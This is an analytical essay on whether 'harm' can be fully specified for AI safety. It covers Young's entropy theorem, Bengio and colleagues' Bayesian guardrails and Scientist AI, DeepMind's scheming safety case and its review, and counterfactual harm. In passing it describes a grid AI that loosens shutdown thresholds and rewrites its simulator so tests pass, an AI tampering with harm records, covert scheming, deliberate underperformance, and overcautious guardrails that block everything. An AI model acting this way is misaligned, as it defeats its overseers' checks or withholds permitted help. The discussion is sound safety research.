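When p is 0.75, this comes to 0.811 bits, which is less than for a fair coin because a guess of "harmful" will usually be right.

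Let O be whether a case is harmful, and let S be some information about the case. The conditional entropy H(O | S) is the uncertainty about O that remains, on average, for someone who knows S. The mutual information I(O; S) is the amount of uncertainty that S removes:

I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S).

Suppose a pharmacy sends out two texts equally often. One is a misprinted dosage table that lists ten times the safe dose and harms everyone who gets it. The other is the correct table, which goes half the time to a nurse and half the time to a poisoner who uses it to poison someone.

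1. All of the misprints and half of the correct tables do harm. That is three quarters of the copies, so harm has an entropy of 0.811 bits.
2. Someone who knows which text went out has no uncertainty about the misprint and 1 bit of uncertainty about the correct table. The average is 0.5 bits, so the text alone gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information.
3. Someone who also knows who received the text has no uncertainty left. The text and its context together give all 0.811 bits.

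### The theorem and its two versions

Young's theorem is that I(O; S) < H(O) whenever O is the truth about harm and S is a specification of it. In words, a specification always carries less information about harm than there is uncertainty about harm. (Young writes I for the specification, which is easy to confuse with the I of mutual information.)

Young also introduces two measures. Semantic entropy is the uncertainty inherent in a concept such as harm. The safety-capability ratio is I(O; S) / H(O), the share of the uncertainty about harm that the specification removes. According to the theorem, this ratio is always below 1. For the pharmacy, the figures are:

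| What one knows | Information about harm | Safety-capability ratio | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 | 75% |
| The text | 0.311 bits | 0.38 | 75% |
| The text and who received it | 0.811 bits | 1 | 100% |

The ratio is a poor measure of safety. Knowing the text raises it from 0 to 0.38, but the best achievable accuracy stays at 75%, the same as calling every copy harmful. A filter that got every verdict backwards would let every harmful copy through and block the rest, yet its ratio would be 1, because anyone who knew about the reversal could work out the truth from its answers.

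Young's argument changed somewhat in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a three-page summary presented in October at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. In the January paper, Young based the result on externality and compared the limit to the halting problem. The conference version omits that comparison and adds the condition that the concept be ambiguous or depend on context, written as H(O) > 0. There, Young attributes the strict inequality to externality together with the data-processing inequality, a standard result. The practical advice also changed, from building systems that can operate safely despite gaps in their specifications to using hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does.

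### Is the inequality strict?

The gap between H(O) and I(O; S) is, by the definition of mutual information, H(O | S), the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known. The gap is zero whenever the specification determines every verdict. So the theorem amounts to the claim that no specification determines every verdict, and the proof has to give a reason to believe this.

Under the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. If the pharmacy's records list the texts but not who received them, no filter built from those records can carry more than 0.311 bits about harm. Young is right that a better learning algorithm wouldn't help. But the inequality sets only an upper limit and allows a filter to reach it, so it doesn't prove that harm can never be fully specified. If the records also list who received each text,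 for example, the limit is 0.811 bits, and a filter can reach it.

The condition H(O) > 0 does not make the inequality strict either. It means only that harmful and harmless cases are both possible. A coin toss also has positive entropy, even though its outcome is unambiguous.

That leaves externality. An international federation sets the rules of chess, so whether a move is legal is external to any chess program. Legality also depends on context, since a player may castle only if the king and the rook involved have not moved, and the position of the pieces may not show this. Some attempted moves are legal and others aren't, so the entropy is positive. Yet a short program that records the game can judge every move correctly. If "external" means only that somebody else decides, chess is a counterexample to the theorem. If it means that no specification can include everything the verdict depends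 on, Young has assumed what the theorem was supposed to prove.

### Entropy needs a definite answer

H(O) exists only if O has a definite value in every case. Young calls this value the ground truth, but it is a harm predicate, so this proof assumes one, as the 2021 theorem does.

Borderline cases make this a problem. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes: one clearly harmful, two clearly harmless, and one that consists of forty minutes of queasiness. The entropy is 1 bit if the queasiness counts as harm and 0.811 bits if it doesn't. A supervaluationist would say that "the entropy of harm is 1 bit" is neither true nor false. Treating "borderline" as a third value gives a definite entropy of 1.5 bits, but a specification that labels all four outcomes correctly then carries all 1.5 bits, so the gap disappears.

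Some philosophers doubt that there is a ground truth even in ordinary cases. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) quotes Alastair Norcross, who denies that "act A harms person X" ever states a fundamental moral fact. For Norcross, the fundamental facts are comparisons between how the person fares under an act and under some alternative to it. On this view, O has no value until somebody chooses the alternative. *Some Acts Really Harm* replies that some purposes, such as compensating people for injuries under tort law, require a definite answer about whether a particular act harmed a particular person. If that reply is right, O has a value, but nothing in Young's proof prevents a specification from matching it.

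Young's argument requires harm to be both definite, so that it has an entropy, and ambiguous, so that a specification falls short. Both are possible if ambiguity is treated as chance. Young suggests estimating the entropy of harm from how much people disagree about cases such as medical triage. Suppose that 70% of people would call an act harmful, and let O be the verdict of one person drawn at random. Even a complete description of the act then leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty about O, so the inequality is strict. But the only information missing from the specification is which person was drawn. The disagreement shows that there is no single standard to specify, which is different from showing that a standard cannot be written down.

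The inequality is also strict if harm depends on future events that nobody can foresee, as with the pharmacy customer who has not yet decided what to do with the dosage table. The remaining uncertainty is then about what will happen, and would exist even if everyone agreed on exactly what harm is.

### How much written rules leave open

The specifications in use today leave some verdicts open, even if Young has not proved that every specification must. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the full text of OpenAI's published specification and asked whether particular replies complied with it. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the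 models interpreted the same principles differently. The study used prompts designed to force a choice between two values, such as a request for a paragraph promising a company's board a guaranteed 50% saving, so ordinary requests would presumably produce less disagreement.

Entropy can measure this kind of ambiguity directly. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and had five models judge whether replies in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

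The researchers then reworded five rules to reduce disagreement among twelve ways of reading them, borrowed from legal interpretation. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and the average entropy of the verdicts fell from 0.413 to 0.033. It also fell sharply for the other four rules, to between 0.016 and 0.096. Most of the seven people who checked the new wordings found no substantial change in meaning. So a large part of the ambiguity in these rules came from their wording, and editing removed it.

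Readers can agree with each other and still be wrong about harm, however, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings may differ from what the rule's author intended. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it. A reply about cooking pasta clearly doesn't promote torture, but readers could disagree about whether it opposes torture. Some of the gain in agreement may therefore come from rules that are easier to satisfy.

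Young's companion paper, *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), treats ambiguity as something a specification could remove. It gives each ambiguous term exactly two possible meanings and constrains how the meanings can be combined. Young proves that determining whether any combination satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard. In the paper's example, "helpful" means either giving users what they request or serving their best interests, and "honest" and "privacy" also have two meanings each. Five of the eight combinations satisfy the constraints, so checking for consistency doesn't identify the intended one. But whoever wrote the specification could identify it by answering three yes-or-no questions. The proof takes the exact meanings as given, so no semantic gap remains once somebody has chosen among them.

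### Unbounded contexts

A better defense of Young's conclusion starts from the fact that specifications are finite, while the situations in which an AI may act are not. With finitely many texts and contexts, a table could list every verdict. Suppose the verdict in each of n contexts is like an independent fair coin toss. The complete list of verdicts then has n bits of entropy, and a specification k bits long can convey at most k of them. If n is larger than k, the specification must leave out some of the information, and if the number of contexts is unlimited, no finite specification can convey every verdict.

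The argument treats the whole harm predicate as uncertain and the specification as a message describing it. The proof is valid, but it depends on treating harm as if coin tosses decided it. One sentence can specify which of infinitely many whole numbers are even, because the even numbers follow a pattern. The question is whether harm also follows a pattern that a finite text can express.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, develop the argument rigorously. A designer describes their preferences to an AI in a message of k bits. The AI turns the message into an objective that scores outcomes, and then, knowing its environment, does whatever scores highest. For the result to be safe on average, the message must satisfy

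k ≥ D / a.

Here a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures how far the required level of safety exceeds what an AI with an unrelated objective would achieve. The division by a reflects the need for backup plans. If each safe outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the AI needs a list of about a million such outcomes. This proof also uses the data-processing inequality, but only to show that an objective built from k bits can hold at most k bits about the designer's preferences.

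The size of the bound depends on the numbers chosen. In a simple case from the paper, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. If 1% of outcomes are safe, a is one in a million, and the AI must reach a safe outcome 90% of the time, then k must be at least 5.5 million bits. That is less than a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. They treat an outcome as a whole future record of what the AI observes, which might take terabytes to specify, and a backup list might need millions or billions of these records.

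Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If its objective is based on the number of outages and the number of simulation tests passed, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers can forbid any one trick once they know about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance.

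The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. The researchers recognize this as a limitation and prove a second version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value. They argue that a group is about as hard to attain as any one of its members. That argument is plausible for small groups of near-identical outcomes, but it fails for a group as broad as "the grid stays on", because a capable AI can nearly always reach some outcome in that group even though almost every particular one is out of reach. If a few broad descriptions cover most of what people care about, a is close to 1 and the bound is small.

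Their result also shows that an incomplete specification can be useful. They prove, under a mild condition, that if something limits how hard the AI optimizes, then however few bits the designer sends, some objective that fits in those bits does better than an uninformed AI would. Young's gap measures uncertainty over all cases, including those that a system limited in this way would never bring about.

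The unlimited supply of contexts also matters less if people can revise the specification. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fit later situations badly, including ones that the AI's own activity creates, but it applies this argument only to specifications that can't be revised. A hospital that amends its rules every month may never have a complete rulebook but may still have a rule for each case by the time it arises.

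### The philosophers Young cites

The conference paper cites Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and W. V. O. Quine to support the view that concepts like harm cannot be reduced to rules. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical makeup. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same thoughts about "water", but their words would have referred to different liquids. What a word refers to can therefore depend on facts outside its speakers' heads.

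This supports Young's premise that the meaning of "harm" may be external, but not the conclusion that harm can never be fully specified. Chemists eventually discovered that water is H₂O, which is a short specification. Kripke's example of gold is similar, since it turned out to be the element with atomic number 79. In both cases, the facts that fix the word's reference were outside the speakers' heads, but people could still discover them and write them down.

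Quine's argument makes the proof harder to state. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speakers' behavior fits either translation. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is correct. If "harm" is indeterminate in this way, neither O nor H(O) has a definite value.

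John McDowell's argument that no purely descriptive rule matches an evaluative concept would help Young more, although the conference paper doesn't cite it. If McDowell is right, any specification in purely descriptive terms will get some cases of harm wrong. A specification could still use the word "harm" itself and rely on a reader who understands it, but the text would then be incomplete on its own, and correct verdicts would depend on the reader.

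## Safety guarantees that leave harm for people to define

An incomplete specification of harm doesn't necessarily prevent useful proofs about an AI system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two groups of colleagues have looked for guarantees that a system will probably not cause harm, and both groups left the definition of harm to other people. The undecidability results don't rule out such guarantees, because they only limit the probability of harm and allow a system to refuse harmless actions.

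### The most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail, a program that examines each action an AI proposes and blocks it if harm is too likely. They represent harm as a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Somebody else supplies this harm predicate and can define harm in any way that gives a yes or no answer.

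How likely harm is depends on how the world works, which the guardrail doesn't know. It therefore keeps a list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Every theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ). After some data D come in, Bayes' rule gives it a posterior weight:

P(τ | D) is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ).

Theories that predicted the data well gain weight, and the others lose it.

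Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. If the right member is in the minority, the committee's average estimate of the risk may be far too low. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's. But a long enough list of theories will include some absurd ones under which every action ends in disaster, so the guardrail should use the highest estimate among only the plausible theories.

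Their first rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. This is the cautious theory, and the guardrail uses its harm probability. They prove that after enough data, this number is at least as high as the true probability of harm:

1. Assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, and that no two theories make identical predictions about the observations. Then the true theory's weight approaches 1, and from some point on no other theory has more.
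2. By definition, the cautious theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's.
3. Since its weight is no larger, its harm probability must be at least as large.

A second rule does not assume independent draws, which are unrealistic for an AI whose actions affect what it sees next. It keeps a theory only if the theory's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all heavier ones, and it returns the highest harm probability that any kept theory gives. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is at least as high as the true theory's harm probability at every step. For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005.

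The designers don't know which theory is true, so they can't look up its prior weight or even be sure it is on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the result, asks whether anyone could enforce such assumptions without already having the assurance the guarantee is supposed to provide.

Bengio and colleagues tried both rules in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and the game explodes if a reward exceeds a set limit. With α close to 0, the second rule rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. Harm in this game has an exact definition that every theory shares, and only the rewards are uncertain, so the experiment tests caution about how the world works but not about what "harm" means.

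### Three readings of one word

The method is also meant to cover what "harm" means. Bengio and colleagues assume that somebody has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the posterior weights reflect any ambiguity in the specification. Each theory then includes an interpretation of the word.

Suppose a hospital has told its AI not to harm patients, and the AI proposes moving a patient to a cheaper painkiller. There are three readings of the rule:

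| What counts as harm | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting injury | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| An extra night in hospital, or anything worse | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Any sickness, including forty minutes of queasiness | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.107. The first rule selects the third reading, which has the largest product, and returns 0.9. If the hospital blocks anything above 0.2, a guardrail that uses the average will allow the change, but one that uses the more cautious first rule will block it. What will probably happen to the patient is the same under all three readings, which differ only in which outcomes count as harms.

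The second rule's answer depends on α. The third reading has 0.1 of the total weight, and the second has 0.22 of the combined weight of the first two. The rule returns 0.9 if α is 0.05, 0.05 if α is 0.15, and 0.01 if α is 0.3.

Suppose the hospital's director wrote the rule and meant the second reading. Somebody then finds a memo in which she complains about extra nights, which she would be ten times as likely to write if she meant the second reading as if she meant either of the others. The weights become about 0.25, 0.71 and 0.04. The second reading now has the largest product, so the first rule returns 0.05 and the patient gets the cheaper drug. The guardrail was stricter while the director's meaning was unclear and loosened when evidence of it arrived, which is a sensible way to treat an unclear instruction.

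### The Scientist AI guarantee

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds a guardrail into a larger design called Scientist AI. The core of the design is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true given a fixed body of data. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so it should have no incentive to steer events. A separate program uses the predictor's estimates of harm to decide which answers to release.

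The designers choose a statement H that some harmful event has occurred, such as the system escaping human oversight or one actor gaining more than a specified share of some resource. The authors regard this choice as a normative decision that people should make. They call whether the designers have chosen well "an important and very difficult normative question that we do not resolve here". They add that a definition of harm that could withstand an AI's attempts to exploit it would arguably already solve the alignment problem.

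H can be written in ordinary language, so the predictor has to interpret it. The predictor has semantic coverage if it never confidently rules out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically justify doing so. Any remaining ambiguity then appears as uncertainty in its estimates. The paper assumes that a well-trained predictor will have this property and suggests testing for it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

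The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of H by at least a chosen threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). This comparison treats withholding as the safe option, as the authors point out.

In the painkiller case, suppose that staying on the present drug has a harm probability of 0.01 on every reading. The predictor averages over the readings, so its single estimate for the change is 0.107. The odds of harm rise about twelvefold, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. On the third reading alone, they would rise almost 900-fold, an increase of 6.8. With a threshold of 3, the guardrail would release the advice, although the 2024 rule would treat the action as 90% likely to do harm. The worrying reading pushes the estimate toward withholding the advice, according to the paper, but doesn't guarantee that the guardrail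 will withhold it.

Many small increases can add up over a long deployment, so the designers also set a residual-risk threshold. This is the largest total increase in the log-odds of H that they will accept from the whole deployment, compared with never releasing anything. A predictor is dangerous if it would exceed this threshold even with the guardrail in place. The main theorem is that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

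If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. Nobody can compute either number directly in practice, but the paper argues that both should be small.

Their argument about R works only for some choices of H. They consider a chatbot that damages the mental health of 100 users, and suppose that this requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each user. If 1% of predictors would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. They stress that these figures are only illustrative. But giving a poisoner a dosage table takes only one mistake, so in that case this reasoning gives no grounds for expecting R to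 be small. Designers can apply the theorem to any event they choose, but they have reason to be reassured by the result only when the harm requires many coordinated errors.

The theorem also measures danger by the best estimate the available data support, so it gives no protection against a hazard the data don't reveal. The residual-risk threshold is a normative choice. A stricter threshold classifies more predictors as dangerous, which can raise R. The paper describes this trade-off but doesn't settle it.

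### When no reading is the true one

Both papers treat ambiguity as ignorance of a correct answer. The definition of semantic coverage refers to "the intended reading", and the 2024 bound refers to a true theory. The hospital director's case fits this description because she had a meaning in mind and the guardrail did not identify it.

Suppose instead that the hospital adopted the rule after consulting its patients, of whom 70% hold the first standard, 20% the second and 10% the third. The numbers are the same as before, but they are now shares of a population. Asking more patients would make the shares more precise, but it wouldn't show that one standard is the true meaning of "harm", because the patients who disagree aren't mistaken about a fact.

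A guardrail that assumes there is a single true reading can go badly wrong here, by treating a minority's standard as a mistake and discarding it. Suppose that under each of its three theories, a different reading is correct, 80% of people report that reading, and 10% report each of the others. A hundred patients answer, and their answers match the shares exactly. The first theory then fits the data better than the third by a factor of 8^60, or about 10^54. Even if all three readings began with equal weight, the third would now have practically none, and the first rule would return 0.01.

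None of the three theories is true here, since they all treat disagreement as error. Bengio and colleagues note that when the truth is not on the list, the weight settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to its own. Here that is the majority's standard. Their proof that the cautious estimate is high enough doesn't apply, because it requires the truth to be on the list.

The method handles borderline cases more easily if epistemicists are right that "harm" has a sharp but unknowable boundary. Evidence can't identify the correct reading, but the second rule can work without that if the correct reading has some prior weight and α is small enough. If supervaluationists are right, the three readings are all admissible ways to make a vague word precise, so 0.7 can't be the probability that the first is the correct one.

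Bengio and colleagues give the best reply in their 2026 paper, where they answer the objection that contested moral claims may be neither true nor false. They propose recording such claims as acts of communication. "Torture is wrong" may or may not have a truth value, but everyone can agree on whether a particular person said it. They accept that their system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth, and they limit their accuracy claims to statements with a definite answer.

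Designers could follow the same approach when they choose H, replacing "the patient suffers harm" with "the patient later says that the treatment harmed them" or "the ethics board rules that it was harmful". These statements are true or false whatever harm really is, so the predictor has something definite to estimate and the mathematics applies. But each version replaces harm with somebody's verdict on harm, and the designers have to decide whose. A patient who dies cannot report harm afterwards, and a board made up of people from the majority will probably apply the majority's standard.

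A recorded verdict can also differ from what happened. The 2024 paper compares a theory in which H means that harm has occurred with one in which H means that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so no amount of data changes their relative weights. Their predictions differ only when the recording fails, for instance because an AI has tampered with it. If the designers define H as a recorded verdict, preventing the record is one way to prevent H.

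### Whether caution protects minorities

Designers who know that people disagree could still put every group's standard on the list and give each a fixed weight. The cautious rule then seems to serve minorities well, because it blocks the painkiller for everyone even though only 10% of patients count queasiness as a harm.

That protection depends on the weight given to their reading. If the third reading had a weight of 0.01 and the other two kept their proportions, the second reading would have the largest product, and the first rule would return 0.05. The patients who object to queasiness would lose their influence without changing their minds. If the weights came from written evidence instead of the designers, a group could lose its influence because few of its members had written anything that the predictor learned from.

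Lowering α lets small groups' views of harm count again, but it also makes the guardrail less useful. If twenty groups each condemn a separate 5% of the AI's possible actions, a guardrail that respects all of them will block everything. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the open problems in the 2024 paper, and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the AI. That could help an AI that has misunderstood its instructions, but when groups disagree about what is harmful, choosing a mentor also means choosing which standard of harm to apply.

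A cautious guardrail also protects only people who object to what the AI does, and some people object when it does nothing. Suppose a hospital's AI can either tell a dying patient her prognosis or withhold it. One family thinks telling her would be cruel, while another thinks hiding the truth would be a serious wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI design, suggests that the guardrail can point toward the safest option when an action may be harmful under some interpretations of a rule. Here each option is harmful by one family's standard, and if silence is the default, the guardrail will favor the family that wants silence.

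### A safety case with an undefined threshold

Another forum post, which has the same title as the 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describes Bengio's ambition as "a safety case involving proofs". A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

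The safety case concludes that the model cannot cause severe harm in this way. It argues that to do so, an AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It then uses test results to argue that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

They don't define "severe harm", but several of them contributed to a longer account of Google DeepMind's approach, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity". By this definition, the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly severe, and a self-driving car crash is not, because fatal crashes happen regularly. For cases between these extremes, Shah and colleagues say that society, rather than Google DeepMind, should decide what counts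 as severe, based on its own tolerance for risk and conception of harm.

Six outside reviewers objected to this in April 2026, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They accept that society has not agreed on what counts as severe harm, and argue that DeepMind must therefore state what scale of harm its safety case covers, because nobody can review a claim whose central term is undefined. To continue their review, they set their own threshold, based on a New York law and a British government risk scale. They counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

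Whether the argument works depends on the choice of threshold. The safety case assumes that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offer two counterexamples, neither of which required any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

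If severe harm begins at $1 billion, as the reviewers define it, the CrowdStrike failure refutes the premise, but the Knight Capital loss was less than half that and doesn't count as severe. If "significantly harm humanity" means something closer to a global catastrophe, neither incident refutes the premise.

Other objections apply wherever the threshold is set. Barrett and colleagues found that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks the relevant abilities in actual use, and that the developers had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The safety case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They were also unsure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

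The theorem by Bengio and colleagues covers every H that meets its conditions, so they can leave H undefined. Google DeepMind can't leave "severe harm" undefined as easily, because a safety case makes a claim about one model, and readers can't check that claim until they know which outcomes it rules out.

Google DeepMind could state a threshold without imposing it on society, for example by using the lowest one that anyone is likely to propose. An argument that a model cannot kill a hundred people also shows that it cannot kill a million, so people with different thresholds could all rely on it. An argument for a low threshold would be harder to make than one for a high threshold, because employees under ordinary oversight have already caused disasters on the scale of the CrowdStrike failure.

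## Definitions of harm that compare what happened with what would have happened

Even people who agree on a threshold for harm, such as 100 deaths, can disagree about which deaths to attribute to an AI system, because some of the people might have died anyway. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to settle such questions by comparing how well off someone is with how well off they would otherwise have been. If this comparison could be computed, a proof about harm would no longer have to take its harm predicate as given.

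### The counterfactual comparative account

According to the counterfactual comparative account, as stated in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (Hanna, 2015), an event harms a person overall if and only if the person is worse off because of it than in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen. The closest possible world is the course of events most like the actual one, but without that event. A poisoner harms the victim because the victim would otherwise have lived. The account resembles the "setback" half of Feinberg's definition. It needs no list of bad conditions, so it can explain why stealing half of a lottery prize harms a winner who is still rich.

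Pre-emption is a problem for this account. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) repeats an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off. The account therefore implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, though most people would say it did.

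The account also has trouble with omissions. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him, although it seems more natural to say that Batman failed to benefit him. Excluding all omissions would go too far, because someone who promises to water a neighbor's plants and lets them die does seem to have done harm.

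Bradley considers the counterfactual account the most plausible, but concludes from these problems that "harm" is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theory should use better-behaved concepts instead. Hanna defends the account against both objections. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that this defense fails and that the two problems have the same cause. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, tries to repair the account by giving priority to the alternatives relevant to the choice a person faces.

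### Two drugs with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a formula. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A weak drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, while a risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%.

A causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation showing how each depends on the others, can be used to work out what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Here three hidden facts determine the outcome: whether the patient is robust enough to survive untreated (50% of patients), resistant to the weak drug (40%), and allergic to the risky drug (20%). In the model, these facts are independent of one another.

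The formula compares the action taken, a, with a default action, ā. If the actual outcome is y, and the outcome under the default would have been y*, then

harm = the expected value of max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)).

U is a utility function, which gives a number for how good each result is for the person. The maximum with 0 prevents one patient's gain from canceling another's loss. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the average harm is the share of patients who die but would have survived under the default. With no treatment as the default, the figures are:

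1. The weak drug cures 60%, and half of the remaining 40% survive without its help, so 80% survive.
2. The risky drug also leaves 80% alive.
3. Patients who die on the weak drug are resistant to it and not robust. They would have died untreated too, so the weak drug's harm is 0.
4. Patients who die on the risky drug are allergic to it. Half of them are robust and would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

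These figures agree with the paper's. The last one depends on the independence assumption. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.20, and if none were, it would be 0.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both drugs raise the chance of survival by 0.30, so an agent that only maximizes survival has no reason to prefer either. But the weak drug has an expected benefit of 0.30 and no expected harm, while the risky drug has an expected benefit of 0.40 and an expected harm of 0.10.

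### Reversing the verdict

The default doesn't have to be no treatment. A hospital that normally prescribes the risky drug might compare everything else with that. The same model then gives these figures for harm:

| Action | Compared with no treatment | Compared with the weak drug | Compared with the risky drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Weak drug | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Risky drug | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

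For the same patients and drugs, the choice of baseline determines which drug does harm. If the baseline is no treatment, only the risky drug does harm. If the baseline is the risky drug, only the weak drug does, because four fifths of the 20% of patients who die on it are not allergic to the risky drug and would have survived on that instead.

Changing the utility function can also reverse the ranking of the two drugs. Suppose that the weak drug leaves every survivor deaf, and the baseline is no treatment. The robust half of the patients would have survived with their hearing, so the drug harms each of them by the utility they lose in going deaf. If life without hearing has a utility of 0.9, the weak drug's harm is 0.05, half the risky drug's. If it has a utility of 0.7, the weak drug's harm is 0.15, more than the risky drug's. Two patients who agree on all the medical facts could therefore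 rank the drugs differently because they value hearing differently.

The table also shows what a hospital would lose under Bradley's proposal. Each entry is the share of patients who die under one option but would have survived under another. The hospital could publish all nine entries without using the word "harm", and a doctor choosing a drug would have the same information. But to apply a rule such as "do no harm", somebody would have to choose which column to use.

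### Agents that ignore counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores an action only by the average of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the circumstances and the outcome. The survival rate is a factual objective, and so is a reward that penalizes deaths on the risky drug more heavily than deaths on the weak one. According to their theorem, for any factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes the objective strictly harmful, meaning that some action that maximizes it does more expected harm than another action with at least as much expected utility for the user. Retraining the agent under the new conditions doesn't change this.

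The theorem assumes that, among the default action and at least two others, the best outcome of any action is better for the user than the worst outcome of any other. In the medical case, this excludes patients who would rather die on one drug than survive on another. The theorem also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

The two drugs show why it works. Suppose the drugs swap mechanisms, so that the "weak" drug now kills allergic patients and the "risky" one merely fails to help resistant patients. Both survival rates are still 80%, so a factual objective gives each drug the same score as before. If it scored the weak drug higher before the swap, it still does, even though that drug now kills people who would have lived. If it scored the drugs equally, it allows the harmful choice both before and after. Like the email classifier in the two-company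 case, the objective lacks a fact that the right answer depends on.

The paper says that agents with factual objectives are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes, which is too strong. If the objective is the user's own utility, a strictly harmful action can at best tie with a harmless one, and the agent might choose the harmless one.

The theorem as stated also needs an exception. An objective that gives 1 to the default action and 0 to every other action is factual, and an agent that maximizes it always takes the default. The default does no harm when compared with itself, so this objective is never strictly harmful. If the default is no treatment, the agent lets half its patients die but is still safe by this definition.

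They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is a positive number that expresses how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss an equal gain. They prove that this objective is never strictly harmful. They tested it on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the baseline. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most, a somewhat lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and reduced the improvement by only 2%. However, the agent needs a causal model to calculate harm, and people have to choose both λ and the baseline.

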